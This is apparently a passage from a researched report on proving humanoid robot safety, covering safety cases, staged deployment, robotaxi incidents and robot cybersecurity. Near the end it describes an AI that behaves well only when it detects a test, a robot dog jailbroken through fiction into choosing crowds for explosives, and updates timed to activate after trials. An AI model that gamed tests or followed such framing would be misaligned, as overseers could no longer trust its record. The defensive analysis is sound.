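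The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies of the conditions are accurate. If the tall boxes, dim light and wet floors always occur on the same shifts, the true rate is one collision in 100 crossings. Unexpected failures can also make the estimate unreliable. Runs with none of the three conditions are rarer in the test than in reality, so a collision in one of them would count as 5.8 collisions, more than the combined weight of the other 125. Testers who found one would need many more runs without the three conditions before they could trust the estimate.

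### Testing each safety function separately

Suppose the VLA makes a dangerous movement towards a person once in 100 hours, and the stopping function fails in one such case in 10,000. The robot then hits someone once in a million hours. Testers need a few thousand hours to estimate how often the VLA makes these movements. To show that the stop fails no more than once in 10,000 times, they need 30,000 provoked stops without a failure, which takes 500 hours at one stop a minute. The Siemens team's published trials with the G1 included 12 provoked stops. For hardware that wears out, engineers already have a failure rate, the PFHD.

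Multiplying the rates assumes that the two failures have unrelated causes. If one dangerous movement in 100 results from glare that also hides the person from the stopping function's sensor, the robot will hit someone at least once in 10,000 hours. That is 100 times the original estimate, and separate tests of the VLA and the stopping function would not reveal the higher rate.

### A safety case for leaving the workcell

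A safety case is a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. UL 4600, a US standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case instead of prescribing a fixed set of tests. The maker breaks the main claim into smaller ones until test results or other evidence can support each one.

Suppose the box-carrying humanoid has worked in a closed-off aisle, and the warehouse now wants to remove the barriers. The main claim is that the robot will seriously injure someone no more than once in a million hours while it works among trained staff. The table shows a first attempt at supporting this claim.

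| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steps into the robot's path no more than once in 200 hours | Camera counts in the aisle over several months | A new shift pattern or a popular short cut |
| The robot fails to detect no more than 1 person in 10,000 | 30,000 varied encounters without a miss | Encounters that are too similar |
| The stop fails no more than once in 10,000 times | 30,000 provoked stops with a full load and no failures | Worn feet, a wet floor or new walking software |
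| The limits still hold after an update | The maker repeats the tests before each release | An urgent overnight patch |

Detection and stopping together fail at most twice in 10,000 encounters. With one encounter every 200 hours, that gives at most one collision per million hours. The claim holds even if every collision causes a serious injury.

This leaves no allowance for injuries from falls. The robot could topple onto someone who never stepped into its path, and even a few such injuries would take the total over the limit. The maker could reduce the walking speed so that at least half of all collisions cause no serious injury. Falls could then cause up to one serious injury in 2 million hours within the limit, but the maker would need separate evidence of how often the robot falls and how often someone is close enough to be hit. A reviewer would find the missing allowance for falls much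 harder to spot in a list of successful tests.

### Koopman's objections

A safety case, as usually defined, covers a specific use in a specific environment. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what prevents misuse, and who or what responds when a machine leaves that environment. The example above assumes trained staff, but nothing in it stops a visitor from entering the aisle or a supervisor from sending the robot to the loading dock. A locked gate or a software boundary would help, and each would need its own claim and evidence.

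Koopman also rejects the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which he says amounts to not being dangerous enough to recall. Koopman (2024) would accept a system only if its safety case shows that it meets every safety constraint. A talk by Koopman (2024) gives one such constraint, that a new technology should not increase the risk to any group. If a robot halved the risk for 95 workers but tripled it for five who move slowly, the average risk would fall by 37.5 per cent. A report that gave only the average would hide the increased risk to those five.

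A good average safety record doesn't determine who is to blame for a particular accident either. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that statistics about the rest of the fleet are irrelevant if a human driver would have been negligent in the same situation, and expects the public to judge each crash by whether a human would have avoided it. The paper's example is a Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian, stopped, then started again and dragged the person along the street.

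The main reply is that the people a safer machine saves never appear in the news. Skeptic's article makes this argument for driverless cars, citing the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024. Banning a robot after one shocking accident could cause more injuries than it prevents. Koopman accepts that the public might judge machines differently if overwhelming evidence showed they were 10 or 100 times safer than people. Humanoid makers have no such evidence yet, so for now a regulator can reasonably demand both a low overall injury rate and a good explanation for each preventable accident.

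### Questions for a buyer or regulator

Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, suggests asking what role the AI plays, what provides the fallback, where the system is meant to operate and which scenarios the maker has validated. A buyer or regulator of capable robots could ask more specific questions:

1. Where may the robot work, and among whom? What stops it from working anywhere else?
2. What does the AI decide, and what protects people if it decides wrongly?
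3. How many hours has the robot worked with people within reach, and at how many sites? With no serious injuries, divide the hours by three to find the rate they support (1 in 10,000 hours for 30,000 hours). With one, divide by 4.7.
4. How many of those hours used the current software? Which tests did the maker repeat after the last update?
5. What counts as a near miss, and who does the counting? Where does the assumed ratio of near misses to injuries come from?
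6. How did the maker measure the real frequency of each simulated condition, and which simulated failures did it reproduce on a real robot?
7. Which single cause, such as glare or a lost radio signal, could defeat two safeguards at once?
8. Does anyone face a higher risk than before, such as cleaners, visitors or people who move slowly?
9. Who outside the company has tried to find gaps in the safety case, and what did they find?
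10. Which events at customers' sites would make the maker withdraw its safety claim, and who can stop the robots if it doesn't?

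## Widening deployment in stages and pulling back

Even a good safety case rests on assumptions about where the robot will work. Gradual deployment tests those assumptions with a few people at a time. The maker and the site's operator should agree in advance on the condition for starting each stage. The plan also needs a way to pull back, because some failures appear only after a stage has begun.

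Small differences between sites can affect how a robot performs. Ultra Robotics, a start-up in Brooklyn, tested a sorting robot for a couple of weeks without a fault, but at the customer's site its suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package. The company's co-founder told Manufacturing Dive that the labels in the laboratory had been on their boxes for weeks, so the glue had had time to stick. Another start-up, Fauna Robotics, trained its robots to get up from many kinds of floor, but later found that a rough carpet in one office interfered with the movement.

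### Six stages for a humanoid

Agility Robotics plans to deploy its robots first in factories and warehouses, then in restricted spaces such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, and only later among the public and in homes. The plan below follows that order, and its conditions are illustrative.

| Stage | Entry condition | What to measure | Who may halt it | How to restore older software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
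| Laboratory | A finished risk assessment and a tether that catches falls | Falls, failed stops, commands that the safety filter changed | Any engineer | Engineers reload it by hand |
| Workcell | Reliable stops with a full load; barriers that withstand a fall | The same, plus task errors and people entering the cell | Any worker | The site reloads it between shifts |
| Shared industrial floor | A safety case for work without barriers | Near misses, human takeovers, detection distances | Any worker | The maker restores it once the robots are parked |
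| Places with trained staff | A new risk assessment that covers patients or visitors who stray in | The same, plus encounters with untrained people | Any member of staff | The same, after staff check that no robot is holding a load |
| Public places | An outside review, and tests with child-sized dummies | The same, plus blocked exits and complaints | Anyone nearby for one robot; the maker or a regulator for all | The maker restores it zone by zone |
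| Homes | Evidence from many real homes; a safe response to a lost connection | The same, plus time under remote control and privacy breaches | Anyone in the home for one robot; the maker or a regulator for all | The robot reloads it while resting on its charger |

Anyone should be able to stop a robot without permission, since a packer who stops one by mistake delays the warehouse by only a few minutes. Restarting it should be harder, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the number of boxes moved should decide when to do it.

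Restoring older software takes more care on a robot than on a phone. The maker has to restore the VLA, the balancing software and their settings together, because it tested them as a set. The older version may also lack a recent security fix. The maker can reduce how often it has to restore older software by updating a few robots first. If 10 robots run a new VLA for a week at 16 hours a day, they log 1,120 hours. A fault that appears on average once in 100 hours will almost certainly show up in that time, but one that appears once in 10,000 hours has only about an 11 per cent chance of doing so.

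Sometimes there is no safe earlier software version to go back to, but a company can still restrict how its robots are used. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists affected systems going back to March 2022, so an older release would probably have done the same. That same day, Waymo used its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding while engineers worked on a lasting fix. A humanoid's maker could likewise stop its robots from handling tall boxes within hours of an accident, long before anyone understood the cause.

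### One gate with numbers

Suppose ten box-carrying humanoids share an aisle with a few trained staff, and the warehouse wants to open the aisle to every worker on every shift. The maker and the warehouse first define what they will count. A near miss is any time a moving robot comes within 0.5 metres of a person. A takeover is any time someone stops or steers a robot because it seems about to do something dangerous. They keep a separate count of rescues of robots that are just stuck.

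They set a limit of one near miss in 10,000 hours. At the earlier ratio of near misses to injuries, that means one serious injury in a million hours. The table uses the same 95 per cent confidence level as the rule of three.

| Near misses so far | Hours needed to pass | Time for ten robots at 16 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 6 months |
| 1 | 47,500 | 10 months |
| 2 | 63,000 | 13 months |
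| 4 | 91,500 | 19 months |

The robots have had one near miss in 47,500 hours, and on that count alone they would appear to pass. Staff have also taken over 12 times, though, and some of those takeovers may have prevented near misses. The engineers replay all 12 in a simulator and find that in three of them the robot would have come too close. With those three included, the observed rate is four events in 47,500 hours, or one in about 11,900. That is within the limit, but the upper bound of one in about 5,200 hours is not, so the aisle stays closed to other workers.

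Carrying on until the figures are good enough weakens the gate. A robot whose true near-miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 30,000 hours without a near miss. If the maker can check again at 47,500 and 63,000 hours, and the robot can pass at any of the three points, its chance of passing rises to about 9 per cent. The two companies should therefore fix the checking points in advance and require somewhat more hours at each.

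Pulling back should require much less evidence than widening deployment. Three near misses in 5,000 hours, about a month's work for the ten robots, would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of happening if the true rate were at the limit. That is reason enough to put the barriers back while engineers look for a cause. A fall within reach of a person, or a second near miss with the same cause as the first, should also be enough to put them back immediately.

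The stage itself also carries a risk. At the limit, there would be about a one in 20 chance of a serious injury over 47,500 hours of work. The staff in the aisle should hear that figure before they agree to work there.

### Starting in industry

Agility has followed the early part of this order more closely than most. It operates at nine customer sites, and its robots have worked 65,000 hours behind barriers, equal to about 13 years for one robot running 5,000 hours a year. Nexithon Technologies found that the customer confirms a count of completed work for only one of the deployments, GXO's in Georgia. Agility doesn't publish the share of tasks that need a person's help, which is one of the figures a gate would depend on.

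The next steps fit a staged plan reasonably well, because Agility can expand a stage it knows while starting the next one with few robots. GXO will add two sites in early 2027 with Digit 4, which works behind barriers. Early access to Digit 5 should begin in the first half of that year, and Agility has built about ten Digit 5 robots so far. Agility's target of up to 25 customer sites by the end of 2027 leaves less time for the ten-month gates in the table.

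Large makers of humanoid robots are starting with industrial sites and leaving homes until last. Claims Journal reported that Agility's Daniel Diez said "the path to getting to the home is through industry". Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst said in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses* that household humanoids were more than ten years away. Boston Dynamics committed its first Atlas humanoids to a centre run by its owner Hyundai and to Google DeepMind, and plans to add more customers in early 2027.

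The case for starting in factories is that they have trained adults, flat floors and a manager who can close an aisle. The weakness is that they lack the toddlers, pets and toys on the stairs that robots will meet in homes. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a training data supplier, argues that homes are nothing like a controlled factory and that robots have to learn from each unexpected failure (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is sound.

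### Starting in homes with a remote operator

The Norwegian-American company 1X has started with homes. Its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit. When the robot can't do a chore by itself, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset can control it remotely.

NEO's status in late 2026 is somewhat unclear. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected it to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as already on sale but controlled by an operator. Hale's buyer's guide *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, updated that month, states that NEO ships to US homes. It is not known how many paying customers have one.

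This approach has serious arguments in its favour. If evidence from warehouses is a poor guide to safety in homes, someone has to collect evidence in homes, and a robot with a human operator may be the safest way to start. The operator can recognise a hot pan or a sleeping cat. NEO is also light, at about 30 kilograms, so at 1 metre per second it has a kinetic energy of 15 joules, compared with 40 for the warehouse humanoid and its box. Its owners have also chosen to have it in the house, whereas a warehouse worker's employer makes the decision to buy a robot.

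But the operator sees only what the cameras show, and always slightly late. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, a robot walking at 1 metre per second covers 40 centimetres before a command to stop arrives, and if the connection fails, the operator can't control the robot at all. The owner's consent doesn't extend to visitors, and a child can't give it. Remote operation also lets a stranger see inside the home.

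When operators remotely control a home robot for part of the time, its total hours of use overstate how much its AI has been tested. Suppose 1,000 home robots each work two hours a day, and operators control them for 90 per cent of that time. After 150 days the company could truthfully advertise 300,000 hours in homes, but the AI would have been in control for only 30,000. Those would also be the easier hours, since the operators take the difficult chores. A change from remote control to AI control should therefore count as a new stage with its own gate, even if the robot stays in the same home.

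Vargas (2026) similarly argues in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

Agility's order of deployment is the better default because the robots' early mistakes happen near trained adults who can walk away. 1X's order is defensible if the robot stays light and slow, the operator supervises one robot at a time, and the company reports AI-controlled hours and injuries separately. Neither company has yet shown that its robot can work safely on its own near a child.

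### California's steps for driverless cars

Driverless cars have gone further through this process than any other robot, and California's version is the best documented. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits: one for testing with a trained driver at the wheel, one for testing without a driver, and one for deployment, which lets the public use the cars. Before testing without a driver, a company must certify that the car can bring itself to a safe stop after a failure. It must also maintain a link to a remote operator and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the car. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

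Companies that test self-driving cars in California report their crashes, and once a year they report how often a driver had to take over or the system gave up control. The DMV can suspend or restrict a company's permit, for example by barring its cars from a type of road.

These steps resemble the humanoid's stages, but when the first robotaxi companies went through them, California set no maximum crash rate for advancing to the next step. A company could also move its cars to a state with looser rules. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, which required no such permit.

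### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 109 metres away, travelling at about 43 miles per hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 27 metres.

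The software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. When it finally recognised the danger, it waited a second before responding, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms.

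At this stage, Uber relied on the person behind the wheel as its safeguard, but that person was watching a television programme on a phone. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn. A supervised stage protects people only if the supervisor stays alert, which is hard when nothing happens for hours. A worker who watches a humanoid for a whole shift faces the same difficulty, so the plan should include breaks, spot checks and a way to tell whether the worker is paying attention.

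In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite the fire department's objections. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise halved its fleet at the request of the California DMV.

Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 6 metres. This safety measure relied on the assumption that nobody was under the car. A humanoid that has fallen on someone could cause a similar injury by trying to get up.

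The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, mainly because, it said, the cars were not safe for the public to use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, officials had at first seen only the video up to the initial stop. Cruise kept its permit for testing with drivers but halted driverless operations across the country two days later. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

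The suspension rightly moved deployment back to an earlier stage, but it came three weeks after the accident and depended on the regulator learning the full story. A stage gate for humanoids should require the company to send the raw recordings of any injury to someone outside the company within a day or two.

### Waymo's record and the human baseline

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Over that distance they had 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to company figures reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

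The second number is an estimate, and building it takes several steps:

1. Take police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities and divide them by the miles people drove there.
2. Match the conditions. Crash rates differ between a freeway and a busy shopping street, so the human miles should come from similar roads.
3. Correct for crashes that nobody reported. About half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries never reach the police, whereas a robotaxi company has to report even minor ones.
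4. Multiply the resulting rate by the robotaxis' mileage to get the expected number of crashes.

Waymo (2023) published a paper on such benchmarks alongside its first large comparison, which covered 7 million miles. In the third step, Waymo's method raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about a third lower, and the reduction would still be about 73 per cent instead of 82 per cent.

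The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. The researchers removed from the companies' records any crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human record. They kept about 22 per cent of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes, in about 50 million miles.

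TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The researchers used judgement in deciding which crashes to remove, but if they had wrongly removed as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's overall crash rate would still be 37 per cent below the human one.

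The institute's president called the results evidence of greater safety "on a limited scale" and said that the federal reporting system couldn't monitor a large expansion. One problem is that Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Cruise had 50 crashes of the kind the researchers counted, but nobody can calculate its crash rate without the mileage.

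Carol Flannagan, of the University of Michigan, said in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) that Waymo now drives enough miles to compare its crash rates directly with those of human drivers. That is true for injuries, but deaths are so rare that 271 million miles is only about the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need for such a comparison if it had no deaths at all. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

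The record isn't enough to determine how much of this the staging achieved. Over the same years Waymo changed its sensors and software, and it took experience from each city to the next. No company released equally good cars everywhere at once for comparison. The results by city don't settle the question either. The institute found crash rates 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 4 per cent above in Austin, but the Austin sample was small and San Francisco's streets are harder to drive than Phoenix's. Cruise went through the same Californian steps and lost its permits, which suggests that the steps alone don't make a car safe.

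A direct test of staging would involve releasing the same robot gradually at some sites and all at once at others, which would expose people to the risk staging is meant to limit. Even without such a test, it is clear that a fault will injure fewer people if fewer people are near the robots when it appears.

### The freeway gate that opened too soon

Waymo's freeway service shows how a company can pull back and how it can return too early. Freeways were a later stage for Waymo, which offered driverless freeway rides in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Two federal filings and the news coverage document the order of events in 2026.

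| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past closure signs into freeway construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 and 19 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes near San Francisco; Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| Later in the year | Freeway rides resume |
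| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, with no fix yet |

In the spring the system worked much as a staged plan should. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a Field Safety Committee, which can restrict driving, and a higher Safety Board, which decides on recalls. The committee acted within a day of the May incidents. It found that the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

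In the autumn the regulator acted first, when the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV judged that Waymo's earlier corrections had not fixed the problem. Before the cars return, it wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

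The ban covers "operating or testing" driverless cars on freeways, according to a DMV spokesperson (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel and carries passengers on ordinary streets. It has therefore gone back two steps on freeways and none on other roads, which is much more precise than shutting down the service.

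Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the second recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars and that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. Waymo's average safety record could still be excellent despite these incidents, because construction zones make up a tiny part of 271 million miles. But the incidents concentrate the risk on road workers, who don't benefit from the rides.

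Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether the update failed, because most of the violations came after it. Reopening a stage should therefore require more than the company's belief that it has found the cause. The humanoid's maker could recreate the near miss with a dummy several hundred times, varying the details, and then repeat the supervised stage before reopening the aisle.

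### How staging fails

Commercial pressure can loosen the conditions for moving to the next stage without anyone deciding to take a risk. Agility's largest order covers 1,000 robots for one customer, which is also a related party. The order depends on milestones and carries warrants (rights to buy shares) that vest as the robots go into service. GXO's chief executive says the company has yet to earn a return on its humanoids. Each side therefore gains from moving quickly, and Agility has had public shareholders since November 2026. These incentives are a reason to publish the conditions for each stage before the results come in, and to have an outsider confirm that the robot met them, although they don't show that Agility has lowered a standard.

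Delay also leaves people at greater risk if the robot is safer than what it replaces. Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented hundreds of injuries, and a slower expansion would have prevented fewer. Makers of humanoid robots can't yet make that argument, because they have no comparable injury records for their robots or for people doing the same work.

Bystanders bear some of the risk without being asked, as Elaine Herzberg did in a test she had not agreed to join. In Austin, school leaders asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times after more than 19 incidents with buses, but the cars stayed on the roads during the recall, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025). It isn't practical to get consent from everyone on a pavement, but a city or a school can consent on their behalf if it has the power to refuse.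 In a warehouse, a workers' safety representative who can close the aisle could do the same.

Remote operators can hide how weak a robot's AI is. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Expanding a fleet multiplies the requests for help. If one operator looks after ten humanoids that each need help 5 per cent of the time, and the requests are independent, two or more robots will need help at once about 9 per cent of the time, and at least one will have to wait. Requests often won't be independent, because one event can affect many robots. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that replies were slow and some cars blocked junctions.

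Other failures can happen only with a large fleet. TNW (2026) reported that a malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis stationary in traffic in Wuhan. That many stopped cars can hold up ambulances across a city, and no trial with five cars would have revealed the problem, however long it ran. Humanoids that sit down when they lose their connection could cause a similar problem in a warehouse. Three of them in an aisle leave room to walk round, but 150 could block the way to the fire exits. Before adding robots, a warehouse operator should deliberately cut the network during a quiet shift, see where the robots stop, and time how long staff take to clear a path.

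## Judging what the measures leave uncovered

A robot can pass its risk assessment, its stress tests and every stage of deployment, and still do great harm if an attacker later takes control of it. Its AI might also have behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. The measures also don't protect people from robots whose makers never applied them.

### One software update away

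*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for RAND, warns that a single software update may be enough to put millions of robots under an attacker's control. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker who found a flaw common to many robots could send them all a malicious goal, and the AI would work out how to pursue it at each site.

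A lone criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone from a distance. In RAND's worst case, a hostile state or an AI acting on its own would direct a fleet of robots, driverless vehicles and drones to carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work. Other vehicles would block the roads that emergency services need.

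The "millions" include driverless cars, drones and household robots, most of which can do little except drive, fly or clean. Only a few thousand humanoids are at work, so the scenario is more a reason to design future robots carefully than a description of today's danger.

RAND arranges the defences as a pyramid. The base is safe design, which includes software that guides a failing robot to a place where it can wait without endangering anyone. Above that comes security against tampering and hacking. At the top are laws, from liability rules to outright bans. The paper's main proposals are:

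| Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Build in only the sensors, strength and computing power that the job needs ("least functionality") | A hijacked robot can do less harm |
| Limit speed, range of motion and torque for some uses | Collisions and grips do less damage |
| Update software only by wire, at an authorised charging station, while the robot is at rest | Nobody can take over a working robot through an update |
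| Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers | Attackers have fewer ways in |
| Keep AGI out of robot controllers and use specialised AI instead | The robot's behaviour is easier to predict |
| Ban the riskiest combinations, such as armed, generally capable robots in civilian use | The worst attacks become harder |

Least functionality is the most convincing of these because it works even if every other defence fails. The box-carrying humanoid, for example, could lift boxes with two padded clamps instead of hands. If it were hijacked, it would struggle to turn a key or open a gas valve.

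Wired updates would also add little inconvenience, since most robots return to a charger every day. But they would not stop an attacker who had broken into the maker's systems, because the charging station would then install the malicious update as if it were genuine.

Two of RAND's ideas conflict for a capable robot. RAND's paper proposes limiting onboard computing power, so that a hijacked robot can't run a large AI model, and blocking most wireless signals. A robot that follows varied spoken instructions needs a large model either on board or over a radio link, so applying both limits strictly would exclude many useful robots.

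Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practice, properly applied, could contain those risks. They also find that most restrictions would have an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot useful are the ones an attacker would exploit. Bans would also be hard to enforce, since a maker could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors couldn't check every robot.

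### Flaws in robots already on sale

Robot makers often don't apply existing security practice properly. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published details of flaws that let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid without a password, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme says a hijacked G1 could pass the attack on to another, but tested this on only two robots in one room.

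Unitree had fixed part of the problem on its servers in July. When The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared, nobody had verified which versions of the robot's own software were safe. Unitree released a new version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and reported no known attacks.

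Makers outside China have this problem too. The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. Spain's cybersecurity agency described three serious flaws in it and knew of no fix. One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop, and another let an attacker lock out the real operator.

On 2 December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of security flaws. Of its 255 records on robots, 65.5 per cent describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group found confirmed fixes for only 49.8 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. It judged that 31.8 per cent of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. These figures describe flaws that researchers found and published, so they don't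 show how often criminals attack robots. Some makers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it.

An attacker may not need a security flaw. Barez and colleagues used only words to get a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for an explosive device, because its AI treated the request as fiction. Encrypting the robot's radio link would not have prevented this.

### One fault in every robot

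A malicious update could disable the stopping function in a whole fleet of robots overnight, whereas random failures rarely affect many robots at once. Suppose 1,000 robots work the same 5,000 hours a year, and each one's stopping function fails dangerously once in a million hours, the highest rate that performance level d allows. Two of them would lose the function within the same hour about once in 400 years.

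A flaw in Shark's robot vacuums shows how this could happen. Each vacuum held a digital certificate that identified it to the maker's servers, but anyone who stole the certificate from one vacuum could use it to send commands to others in the same region. The researcher who found the flaw reported it in March, and it was still open in mid-July, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026). The researcher took control of only one other vacuum, which they also owned, but in a day of monitoring one region they saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers.

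The maker fixed the flaw on its servers on 20 July, and owners didn't have to install anything. The repair was quick because control was centralized, which had also made the attack possible. Humanoid makers should therefore give each robot credentials that work only for that robot, and limit how many robots one account can command.

When robots learn from one another, one compromised robot could also feed manipulated lessons into the software that the whole fleet shares, as Kolhar (2026) points out in *We know how to build smarter robots*. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI writing in a personal capacity, recommends checking where each lesson came from and screening for unusual ones before combining them.

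Updating a few robots first catches accidental faults but not necessarily deliberate ones. An attacker can write code that does nothing until a set date. If the maker tried the update on ten robots for a week before that date, all ten would run perfectly and the maker would release it to the rest.

A common scoring method can also hide fleet-wide failures. It multiplies ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In Kolhar's example, a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1, or 10. A trivial failure that is equally rare but hard to detect scores 1 × 1 × 10, which is also 10. A maker should therefore separately assess anything that could affect the whole fleet, however unlikely it seems.

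### A ban based on where the robot was made

In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment it considers a security risk, partly because someone might hijack them remotely (FCC, 2026). New models generally can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the US. According to an FCC (2026) fact sheet, the rule covers mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds, and shops may still sell models the regulator has already authorised.

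A reasonable argument for considering a robot's origin is that the maker controls the updates, and a government could force the maker to misuse them. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if Chinese companies came to dominate the market, China could use their robots for espionage or sabotage.

But the rule requires no security test of American-made robots, even though the flaws in the Vision 60 show that they can be insecure too. The Department of War can exempt a foreign robot it judges safe, but the applicant must also commit to a plan for moving production to the US, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Covered List Roundup*. That condition may serve industrial policy, but it doesn't make the robot harder to hijack.

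Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, reports that the FCC will allow security updates until 2029 for foreign robots already on the market. RAND fears that an attack could come through these updates. But blocking them would probably be worse for now, because known flaws would go unrepaired and any criminal could exploit them.

### When good behaviour in tests proves little

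Stress tests and staged deployment rely on the assumption that a robot will later behave much as it did under test. This is reasonable for mechanical parts, because a gearbox under the same load wears the same way in a laboratory as in a warehouse. But a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, might behave well only when it detects a test.

Suppose a robot's engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that its AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would recognise every test and pass it, 50,000 simulated crossings without a failure should not change their estimate, because a safe AI would also have passed.

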